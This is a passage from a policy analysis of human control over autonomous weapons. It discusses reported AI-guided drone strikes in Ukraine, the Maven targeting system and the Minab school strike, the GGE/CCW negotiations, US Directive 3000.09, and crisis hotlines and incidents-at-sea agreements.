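Finally, the commander can plan for the loss of contact. The boat could not receive a recall order, so it could instead deactivate its weapons after, say, five minutes without a signal. But Belmar could then disarm the whole patrol with a jammer. A reasonable compromise is for the boat to lose only its permission to fire on ships and keep shooting down incoming missiles.

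These limits work best together. A commander who combines them can say before launch that the worst outcome is one missile in or near a small area within two hours. The commander cannot tell whether the boat will make a mistake, but knows roughly how big a mistake could be and can ask the government whether it would accept that risk this week.

### Ukraine's test of "Terminator mode"

Two recent attacks in Ukraine apparently involved weapons that nobody could supervise or stop. The evidence for both has gaps.

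In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front line to find and attack targets on their own. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and the people watching concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

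Kokhanovskyy did say this, but the events he describes rest on his own account, and he makes drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't. Ukraine officially says it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. The claim is not far-fetched, however. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently in Crimea. It reports no known deaths from those tests.

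If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the last human decision was to choose an area and launch the drones towards it with the autonomous mode switched on. The battery presumably limited how long the drones could operate, but the limit on target types seems to have been very loose.

Post-attack assessment was also weak. An observer flying over afterwards can count bodies and vehicles but cannot tell what a drone detected or why it attacked. A dead soldier who had been trying to surrender would look the same from above as one who had not. A Small Wars Journal article predicts that this problem will spread, because weapons without a data link leave no operator logs or video for investigators, and governments can more easily deny violations.

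### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that station. Once it was close, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, according to Ukrainian officials and drone experts. It hit a wall before reaching the tanks.

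Nobody disputes the deaths, and there is good evidence that Russia was using drones with powerful onboard computers in the city. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed an Nvidia computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed the model, which costs a few hundred dollars. But as Meduza points out, the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people.

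The claim that the AI selected the target rests on Ukrainian investigators, who say that the drones had no antennas and that the group of about six that attacked that day sent no radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering, but it doesn't show that software was choosing targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The computer isn't conclusive evidence, since it may have been there for navigation, which also relied on stored pictures of the terrain. The strongest evidence is the unencrypted code, which the investigators say listed the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. Outside experts would have to examine the code to confirm this.

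CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* makes the Ukrainian account more plausible. It describes another Russian drone, the V2U, which also lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and appears to select its own targets. This description also relies partly on Ukrainian technical analysis, so it is not fully independent.

The last human decision was to enter the route to the petrol station and launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That description understates what they decided. If Kramer's sources are right, people chose to attack a specific petrol station in a city, where they could expect to find civilians, and left the software to pick a spot within it, perhaps which tank to hit.

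The attack also shows that limits on area and target type can fail to protect people nearby. The drone stayed on its route and, as far as anyone knows, was searching for the kind of object it had been trained to find, but neither limit protected the people standing near the wall.

### A time budget for a ship under attack

A ship's crew supervising its own defences has no trouble with radio links but may have very little time. Suppose that the ship detects a threat 20 km away, closing at 250 metres per second. It will arrive in 20,000 / 250 = 80 seconds. The software needs 15 seconds to classify it and another 5 to alert the operator and show her the result. The interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it. That leaves

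80 − 15 − 5 − 30 = 30 seconds

for her to decide. If ten threats arrive together and she has to judge each one separately, she has 3 seconds for each. The participants who identified aircraft in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had 7 or 10.

These numbers are invented, and they slightly overstate the time available because the interceptor is assumed to meet the threat at the ship's side. Destroying it 2 km away would leave the operator 8 seconds less. If the captain wants to hold 30 seconds in reserve for a second interceptor in case the first one misses, the operator has no time left. The threat's speed of 250 metres per second is 900 km/h, about as fast as an airliner cruises, so the operator cannot rule out an airliner from speed alone.

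| Change to the example | Seconds until arrival | Seconds left to decide | Seconds each for ten threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 30 | 3 |
| Software classifies in 5 seconds instead of 15 | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| Ship detects the threat at 40 km | 160 | 110 | 11 |
| Threat closes at 400 metres per second | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Faster software helps the operator only a little here. Detecting the threat at twice the distance helps much more, though a faster missile can cancel that gain. The comparison suggests that a navy worried about human control should spend money on better sensors and on keeping ships further from danger.

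### When a veto stops being real

If the operator does not decide within her 30 seconds, the ship fires when she has only a veto, but it does not defend itself when it needs her approval to fire. Almost any captain facing ten missiles would choose to give the operator only a veto, or to automate the defense fully.

An operator has a real veto only if she can learn something that might change her mind and then stop the weapon in time. Suppose the quickest useful check, such as looking at a second sensor, takes 10 seconds. If she has 30 seconds to decide, she can check three threats. From the fourth onwards she is guessing or trusting the software, even though her veto button still works. If the interceptor can destroy itself on command, she can also use part of its flight time, which might be enough to check one or two more.

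Two operators could get some of that time back by sharing the threats. Or the captain could treat the whole raid as one decision and spend the 30 seconds judging whether ten objects flying in formation at the ship could be anything other than an attack. That is a sensible question, and she can probably answer it, but she would not identify one airliner among nine missiles this way.

Armed forces could use exercises to measure whether operators' vetoes work. They could insert tracks that the software has labelled wrongly and count how often operators stop the engagement, at different speeds and with different numbers of threats. If operators veto wrong engagements no more often than right ones, their supervision adds nothing, and they should stop counting it as a safeguard. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, so more time does not guarantee a better result.

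The experts in Nadibaidze's survey thought that AI systems should not reduce human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". A ship's missile defences probably can't meet that standard once the shooting starts, so people have to make most of the judgements before the captain switches on the automatic mode.

### A thousand targets a day in Iran

In the war with Iran in 2026, the United States used AI mainly for decision support. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before the system existed. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026).

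Officially, the last human decision in each of these strikes was an officer's order. DefenseScoop quoted the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It is less clear how much thought went into those decisions. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike, and warns that they may rely too much on the system. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, asks in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) what kind of supervision would keep an operator from being a rubber stamp.

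Many people can review different targets at once, so a rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, is not comparable to the ship's time budget. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven had about 20 people in its targeting cell and matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had worked around the clock on those thousand targets, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one person's time. Many of the targets had also been on a list for years. Reviewers may well have had time to exercise judgement, but that depends on how many of them there were and what else they had to do.

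CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement. It supports the claim about speed with numbers, but the claim about quality is much weaker because CSIS gives no error rates and takes some of its information from Palantir's own documents.

The best-known mistake of the war was an American strike on 28 February that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children, according to Michigan Public (2026). In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame.

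Albergotti's sources, former officials and others familiar with the campaign, blame the people who built the target list, though many people first blamed AI. The school stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school, but analysts either missed this or never entered it in the database. The military had chosen the compound, a fixed target, in advance, so AI would have had little part in selecting it. The sources are anonymous, and some may have reasons to defend the software, but their account fits the finding about old data.

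Albergotti's further claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this error is more doubtful. A program that compared new pictures with old ones might have caught the error, but one that relied on the same database would have repeated it.

Later reports make the human review look worse. Albergotti thought that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, says that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is true, AI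 could have contributed without choosing the target, by helping to set a pace at which checking seemed too slow. No public evidence yet shows that it did.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to meet the IHL duty to take all feasible precautions. The last human decision was the order to launch a Tomahawk cruise missile, but the officer who gave it may have seen only an approved military target. The last good chance to save the school was probably the review a day or two earlier, when someone could still have compared the pictures. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent such mistakes, but Hegseth had drastically cut it before the war.

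## Rules states have written on human control

States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, including the duty of precaution that Human Rights Watch thinks the United States failed to meet at Minab. They disagree about whether these weapons need their own rules. The GGE has discussed the question since 2017 and agreed in September 2026 on the contents of a possible instrument. In November, the CCW's members could not agree to turn those contents into a treaty.

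### The December 2025 draft

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates were supposed to settle what the rules would be before anyone decided whether they would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems), would ban the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For all other autonomous weapons, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five ways to secure it:

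- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human being assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in the field.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can disable or destroy itself.
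- It operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

These are roughly the limits that Astria's commander could set on a patrol boat before losing contact with it. The list had no numbers, so it left open whether a perimeter could be five miles across or five hundred. The measures were also weaker than the bans, which were flat prohibitions, because states only "should" take them. The draft called for states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", and it would be hard to show that a state had failed to meet that standard.

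### What changed by September

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after a week of late changes. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report where its wording is on record, and otherwise with the drafts delegates debated in the last weeks.

| Subject | December 2025 | July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" in the adopted report |
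| Law that human control must secure | International law, "in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict, in the chair's summary of the adopted report |
| Parts of the weapon | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" in the adopted report |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | No such limit in the July draft |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits to set | Missing from the chair's proposals in the last week |
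| Simulations for testing | "Realistic" | The word "realistic" missing from the last week's draft |

Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" still leaves the judgement to people, but some of the control could now come from a weapon's design or from the way an armed force is organised. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, Israel welcomed the change, saying that the old phrase suggested continuous human control while the weapon operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one.

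Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because in air defence threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. That is a fair point about missiles, but looser wording would also cover cases where people have time to intervene, such as a boat next to a frigate that has not moved for a week. Bangladesh warned against this kind of loosening, saying that phrases such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options.

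The ICRC took a position between these camps, telling the United Nations meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This conceded much of what Israel and Singapore wanted. The remaining dispute was whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC said that all of them are required, even if the details vary, while Canada said they were neither existing nor cumulative obligations.

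The definition of the weapon also changed. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can find, choose and attack a target, causing death, without "intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thinks this may cover too much. For example, a military weather station can supply data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The old definition excluded such equipment by requiring functional integration. Under the new one, a network of sensors that merely "operate together" with a weapon might count as part of it, and states might have to put the whole network through legal review. According to In den Bosch, the new phrase means the same as the old one.

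Hours before the report's adoption, the chair also recorded how the group understood the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. Whether a system meets it depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If personnel choose a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they only name a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them, the weapon still counts as autonomous. On this reading, the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia would count as autonomous if Ukrainian investigators are right that its software chose an object at the petrol station. Russia could reply that its operators had chosen the petrol station.

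### Different readings of the same report

Türkiye put its interpretation of the report on record before it was adopted without a vote that evening. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye takes the word "must" in the report to restate duties that a given state already has. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

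Austria was disappointed with the same text. A week later, at a meeting to prepare the review conference, its delegate regretted that "important paragraphs" had disappeared and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result". Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a view close to Austria's, saying that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

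Türkiye is right about the report's present legal effect, because an expert group's report creates no obligations. The GGE recommended that states endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". But the report gives future negotiators a starting point, and any state that wants to restore a deleted limit will have to persuade all the others.

### The November conference

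Supporters of a treaty went into the CCW's review conference with a majority. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, more than 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. They included 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to open negotiations.

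The campaign's count had risen to 98 by the middle of the conference. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes all of them as supporters, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty, so some may be less committed. The level of support did not affect the outcome, because a single objection can block a decision in the CCW, and the United States and Russia both objected.

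On 21 November the conference gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the campaigner Beatrice Fihn describing the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

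The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument, not just elements of one. It still falls far short of what UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in 2023, which was that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The states that refused a treaty mandate this year can also refuse a treaty in 2028.

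Supporters could also negotiate in another forum. States did this to conclude treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Russia told the United Nations preparatory meeting that moving talks on autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without the main military powers might still create some stigma, but it would not bind the navies most likely to meet at a disputed shoal.

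### The case for binding rules

The best argument for a treaty is that existing law requires an attack to be lawful but barely addresses how far in advance, or over how wide an area, a commander can make that judgement. IHL requires the commander to judge whether a target is lawful and whether civilian harm would be excessive. With an ordinary weapon, the commander knows the target when making that judgement, but an autonomous weapon selects its target afterwards, perhaps once the situation has changed.

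The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while they are aboard, but it may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank, warship or military radar is very unlikely to change in this way. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", a restriction it traces to earlier versions of the draft. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or trying to surrender. The July draft contained neither rule.

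Supporters have other reasons too. Panama argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when a weapon causes a violation. Austria fears that without common rules, countries will interpret the law differently. The ICRC adds that the measures in the text reflect what armed forces already do with existing weapons. That should make the measures easy to accept, but it also makes it less clear why a treaty is needed to require them.

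### The case for existing law

American delegates reply that IHL already demands human judgement where it matters, in telling civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. Their main objection, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), is that no single threshold of control can fit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a base may need much less human input than a loitering munition over a city. A fixed threshold would also restrain the states that obey it but not adversaries that ignore it. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

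Russia's delegate told the United Nations preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can make it easier to comply with international humanitarian law. If a machine does aim better than a frightened conscript, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia accepts human control as an important element of compliance, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

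The difficulty of verification also supports this side. If the difference between a remotely controlled boat and an autonomous one is a checkbox in the software, as Altmann and Sauer suggest, Astria could not tell whether Belmar was keeping a promise about autonomy. But that is a reason not to expect too much of a treaty, and it applies equally to a promise to use good judgement.

The objection to fixed thresholds is weaker against the draft, which set none. Its phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The main difference is that under a treaty other states could say that the United States had got the level wrong, which only the United States can do under its own policy.

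The Lieber Institute article also cites Israel's Lavender system, which recommended people as targets in Gaza. Its operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each person before authorising a strike. This is a problem for flexible standards, because an armed force could call that an appropriate level of judgement during a busy period. The GGE's text on autonomous weapons would not have covered Lavender either, because it was a decision-support system and a person approved each target.

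### Directive 3000.09 and the Anthropic dispute

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Lieber Institute's article, this means being able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. The directive is less strict than that, because it also provides for weapons that nobody can stop once they are active.

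An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The officials check, among other things, the weapon's testing, its safeguards against failure and its legal review.

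The 2023 version exempts several kinds of system from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks by engaging objects, such as missiles;
- supervised systems that engage objects to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

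The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, though not the legal review.

Most of these exemptions are sensible, because an under secretary doesn't need to review every ship's missile defence. The exemption for uncrewed vessels is more worrying in a crisis. If Astria had the same policy, it could argue that its boats were defending themselves under supervision, and that a frigate is an object. A lawyer might reject the second claim because the frigate has two hundred people on board, but Astria would still have a plausible case for exempting the most dangerous boats at the shoal from review.

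The directive was still the basis of American policy in May 2026, when the Lieber Institute published its article. It is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress or another country's consent. This is partly why the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic mattered. The Pentagon resisted further contract restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and insisted on access to Anthropic's models for "any lawful use". It then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

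The Pentagon has a strong argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces fight within the law. Soldiers also can't stop in the middle of an operation to work out whether a company's terms allow it. But a contract allowing "any lawful use" adds no protection if the law does not specify how much human control a weapon needs, and the GGE has failed to settle that question. A contract that refers to existing policy may protect little more if the company is no longer entitled to the old standard after the policy changes. Since no frontier language model was publicly known to be in an American autonomous weapon, the two sides were mostly arguing about future uses.

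### Europe and China

European governments mostly support a "two-tier" approach, which would ban weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), France and Germany have promoted it since 2021. In September 2025 they joined 37 other CCW parties in declaring the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

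States agree less about what the ban would cover. Germany says that people must make life-and-death decisions, and that how much control they need depends on the weapon and the context. France would ban "fully autonomous" weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and allow "partially autonomous" ones with suitable safeguards throughout their life cycle. France's ban might affect hardly any real weapons, because armed forces rarely want a weapon outside their command. Even the Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode", if the story is true, were launched by a military unit.

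Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it defines these as weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement". It did not join the 2025 statement, and the Lieber Institute places its position closer to that of the United States than to Germany's. The Netherlands and various Nordic, Baltic and eastern European countries also prefer flexible wording.

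Europe may have more practical effect through funding than through diplomacy. The European Defence Fund only supports joint military projects that keep meaningful human control over lethal decisions. However, European programmes rely heavily on American cloud services, algorithms and components, so it is unclear how well governments could enforce their standard in systems they did not build.

China's position is less clear. In a 2022 paper for the GGE, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must meet all of these conditions to count as unacceptable, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. In September 2026 China welcomed the GGE's report and told the United Nations preparatory meeting that it supports developing rules for new technologies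 within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone. It can therefore appear more open to new rules than Russia without committing to a treaty.

### How far the rules address escalation

States have approached autonomous weapons primarily through IHL, as Human Rights Watch points out. IHL limits the harm that people do in a war, but contains few rules on how to avoid one. Astria could follow every limit in the December draft and its boat could still kill four sailors by firing on Belmar's frigate when the frigate came closer than Astria's rules allowed. The frigate is a warship with no civilians aboard. The boat would have stayed in its area, fired once and been able to accept an order to stop, and an officer would have assessed the law beforehand.

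Astria might well have broken a different body of law, the rules on when a state may use force at all, which matter most before a war begins. Bangladesh wanted the GGE's text to refer to international law broadly, partly to include the law on the use of force. Israel objected that this would bring in obligations from other legal regimes, and the United States proposed narrower wording. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions only law "applicable in armed conflict". The narrower wording loses little, because the UN Charter binds states whether or not the GGE mentions it, but it gives weapon designers and commanders less reason to think about the period before the fighting starts.

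The GGE's measures are more useful against accidental escalation. Realistic testing makes a wrong engagement less likely, and the limits contain the damage if one happens. The limit on engagements therefore matters for crises as well as for civilians, but the chair's last-week proposals left it out. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored, and the ICRC said it gives useful and concrete guidance on the scale of an operation.

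The texts are less useful to a government trying to prove that a shot was a mistake. The December draft required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of IHL, but did not require them to show the results to the other side. Türkiye stated that nobody should read the final report as requiring states to share source code or training data, which is the kind of evidence Belmar would want from Astria.

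Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap. It aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as a boat firing on the wrong ship, but it does not cover a boat that fires on the ship its commander intended in a place where the adversary regards any shot as the start of a war.

The GGE could narrow the gap in its next two years by adding a measure that requires whoever authorises an autonomous weapon to consider how an adversary is likely to interpret the weapon's actions, much as CNAS wants officers to do. The rule would be vague, and nobody could verify compliance. But it would not stop governments from developing any weapon, and even those that dislike new humanitarian limits have an interest in avoiding an accidental war started by an autonomous patrol boat.

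## Agreements and communication between rival states in a crisis

Even if the GGE never produces a treaty, Astria and Belmar can prepare for one of their boats firing by mistake. Rival states have prepared for such accidents for decades with direct lines, rules for encounters at sea and promises about nuclear weapons. These measures can make a first shot less likely and give both governments time to find out what happened if there is one, but they cannot stop two groups of boats that are already exchanging fire at machine speed.

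### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The next year the superpowers set up a direct teletype line. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the carrier aircraft flying towards the ship were going only to investigate. Without that message, Moscow might have thought the planes were heading for its ally Egypt.

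Johnson could send a true message because he knew the pilots' orders. An Astrian minister who wants to say the boats are only on patrol has to know what rules their software follows, and whether any boat has lost contact and is still following older ones. Kosygin had some reason to believe Johnson, because Soviet ships nearby could watch the aircraft, and a lie would have made the hotline useless the next time.

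A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take their calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008. China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. If calls depend on good relations, a hotline is least likely to be answered during a crisis.

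Astria and Belmar would probably do better with a line between the duty officers at their naval headquarters, who could test it every day. Each officer would need standing permission to say a few things without asking a minister, such as that a boat has fired and that headquarters is finding out why. A duty officer could have called Belmar within two or three minutes of the shooting, but Astria's defence minister didn't hear about it for twenty.

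### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in 1967. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their navies:

- Ships keep far enough apart to avoid a collision, even when one is shadowing the other.
- They do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships.
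- They use agreed signals to show what they are doing.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas.
- The navies exchange information about incidents and meet every year to discuss them.

The agreement did not limit weapons or require anyone to reveal how they worked, but it made behaviour easier to interpret. If crews rarely aim guns at each other, a captain who sees a gun turning towards the ship has more reason to worry.

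The agreement could not prevent deliberate confrontations, such as the one in 1988 when two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement covered only waters outside territorial limits, and Astria and Belmar would have the same problem at a shoal that both claim. Their agreement would have to state that its rules apply at the shoal regardless of who owns it.

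The rules also depend on someone on each bridge being able to recognise a signal. For Astria's promise to hold for uncrewed boats, its navy has to know that their software recognises the agreed signals and keeps the boats at a distance in bad weather as well as good. A few hundred uneventful encounters might convince Belmar, but a software update can change every boat overnight, making those encounters a much weaker guide to how the boats will behave.

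### An agreement for autonomous craft

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree in advance how such systems should behave around other forces. They also discussed marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

A separate agreement is useful partly because the legal status of uncrewed craft is unclear. The law of the sea defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew, so Astria's boats might not count as warships. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later.

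Suppose Astria promises that its boats will stay two nautical miles from any crewed ship and turn away if one approaches. A boat travelling at 30 knots takes four minutes to cover that distance, so the captain of a stationary frigate who sees one come closer than that has up to four minutes to call somebody. To make this promise, Astria must know that the boats can distinguish crewed ships from uncrewed ones. Belmar can use radar to check whether the boats keep their distance. The drawback is that Belmar can then force the boats to move by sailing crewed ships at them.

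Astria could also announce what would make its boats fire. This would help prevent inadvertent escalation, since Belmar would know where the line is, but it would also tell Belmar exactly how close it can safely come. Astria could reduce that risk by announcing a line somewhat further out than the real one.

Declared zones are simpler. The two navies could agree to keep all armed autonomous craft out of a zone around the shoal. They can keep that promise only if the boats know where they are, even when someone is feeding them false satellite positions, but Belmar can watch the zone for violations. However, people can misunderstand what a zone means for ships outside it. In 1982 Britain declared an exclusion zone around the Falkland Islands, then sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside it, killing 323 people. Britain had separately warned Argentina that it might attack threatening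 ships anywhere, but many people had assumed that ships outside the zone were safe.

Markings would let a captain identify what kind of craft is approaching. Ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights at night so that others keep clear. An autonomous boat could show a similar signal automatically whenever it loses contact with its operators. The frigate's captain would then know that nobody will answer the radio, and that if the boat fires, it may do so without anyone having ordered the shot that night. Astria's navy would dislike the idea, because Belmar could also see from the light that its jamming was working. Belmar could not be sure that an unlit boat was in contact with its operators.

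### Saying that it was a mistake

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed deep inside Pakistan. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and India admitted it only on 11 March, although the two armies have a hotline. Pakistan complained that India should have told it immediately. India initially blamed a technical malfunction. In August, after an inquiry, it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

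Pakistan did not retaliate, partly because nobody had died. India's statement still shows how easily a government can name a cause before it knows one. Astria will be tempted to do the same, because "malfunction" sounds better than "we don't know". The table lists what Astria's minister would need to know before making each statement on the night of the shooting.

| Statement | What the minister must know for it to be true | What Belmar can check |
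| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our government did not order this attack" | That nobody gave the order, and that the boat was not following a firing rule the government approved months ago | Very little that night |
| "It was a malfunction" | That the software departed from its settings, which engineers may need days to establish | Only the data that Astria hands over |
| "Our boats will not fire on your ships again" | That every boat has received and accepted the new order | Whether they fire |
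| "Our boats are returning to port" | Where every boat is, and that it is obeying | Their movements, by radar or satellite |

Belmar has more reason to believe the last statement than the others, because it can watch the boats leave and because Astria gives up its position at the shoal by withdrawing them. Astria should therefore first say what it is doing, and explain the cause when it knows more.

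Suppose that Astria has 20 boats at sea and only 17 acknowledge the order to withdraw. Astria's minister cannot truthfully promise that no boat will fire, but can tell Belmar that three boats are out of contact, give their last known positions, and add that their permission to fire expires at four in the morning. If Astria set that time limit before the boats left, it applies even though nobody can reach them. Giving the positions also makes the message more convincing, because it makes the boats easier for Belmar to sink. A government planning a second attack would be unlikely to reveal them, although it might sacrifice three boats as a trick.

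### Nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia has not joined any such commitment.

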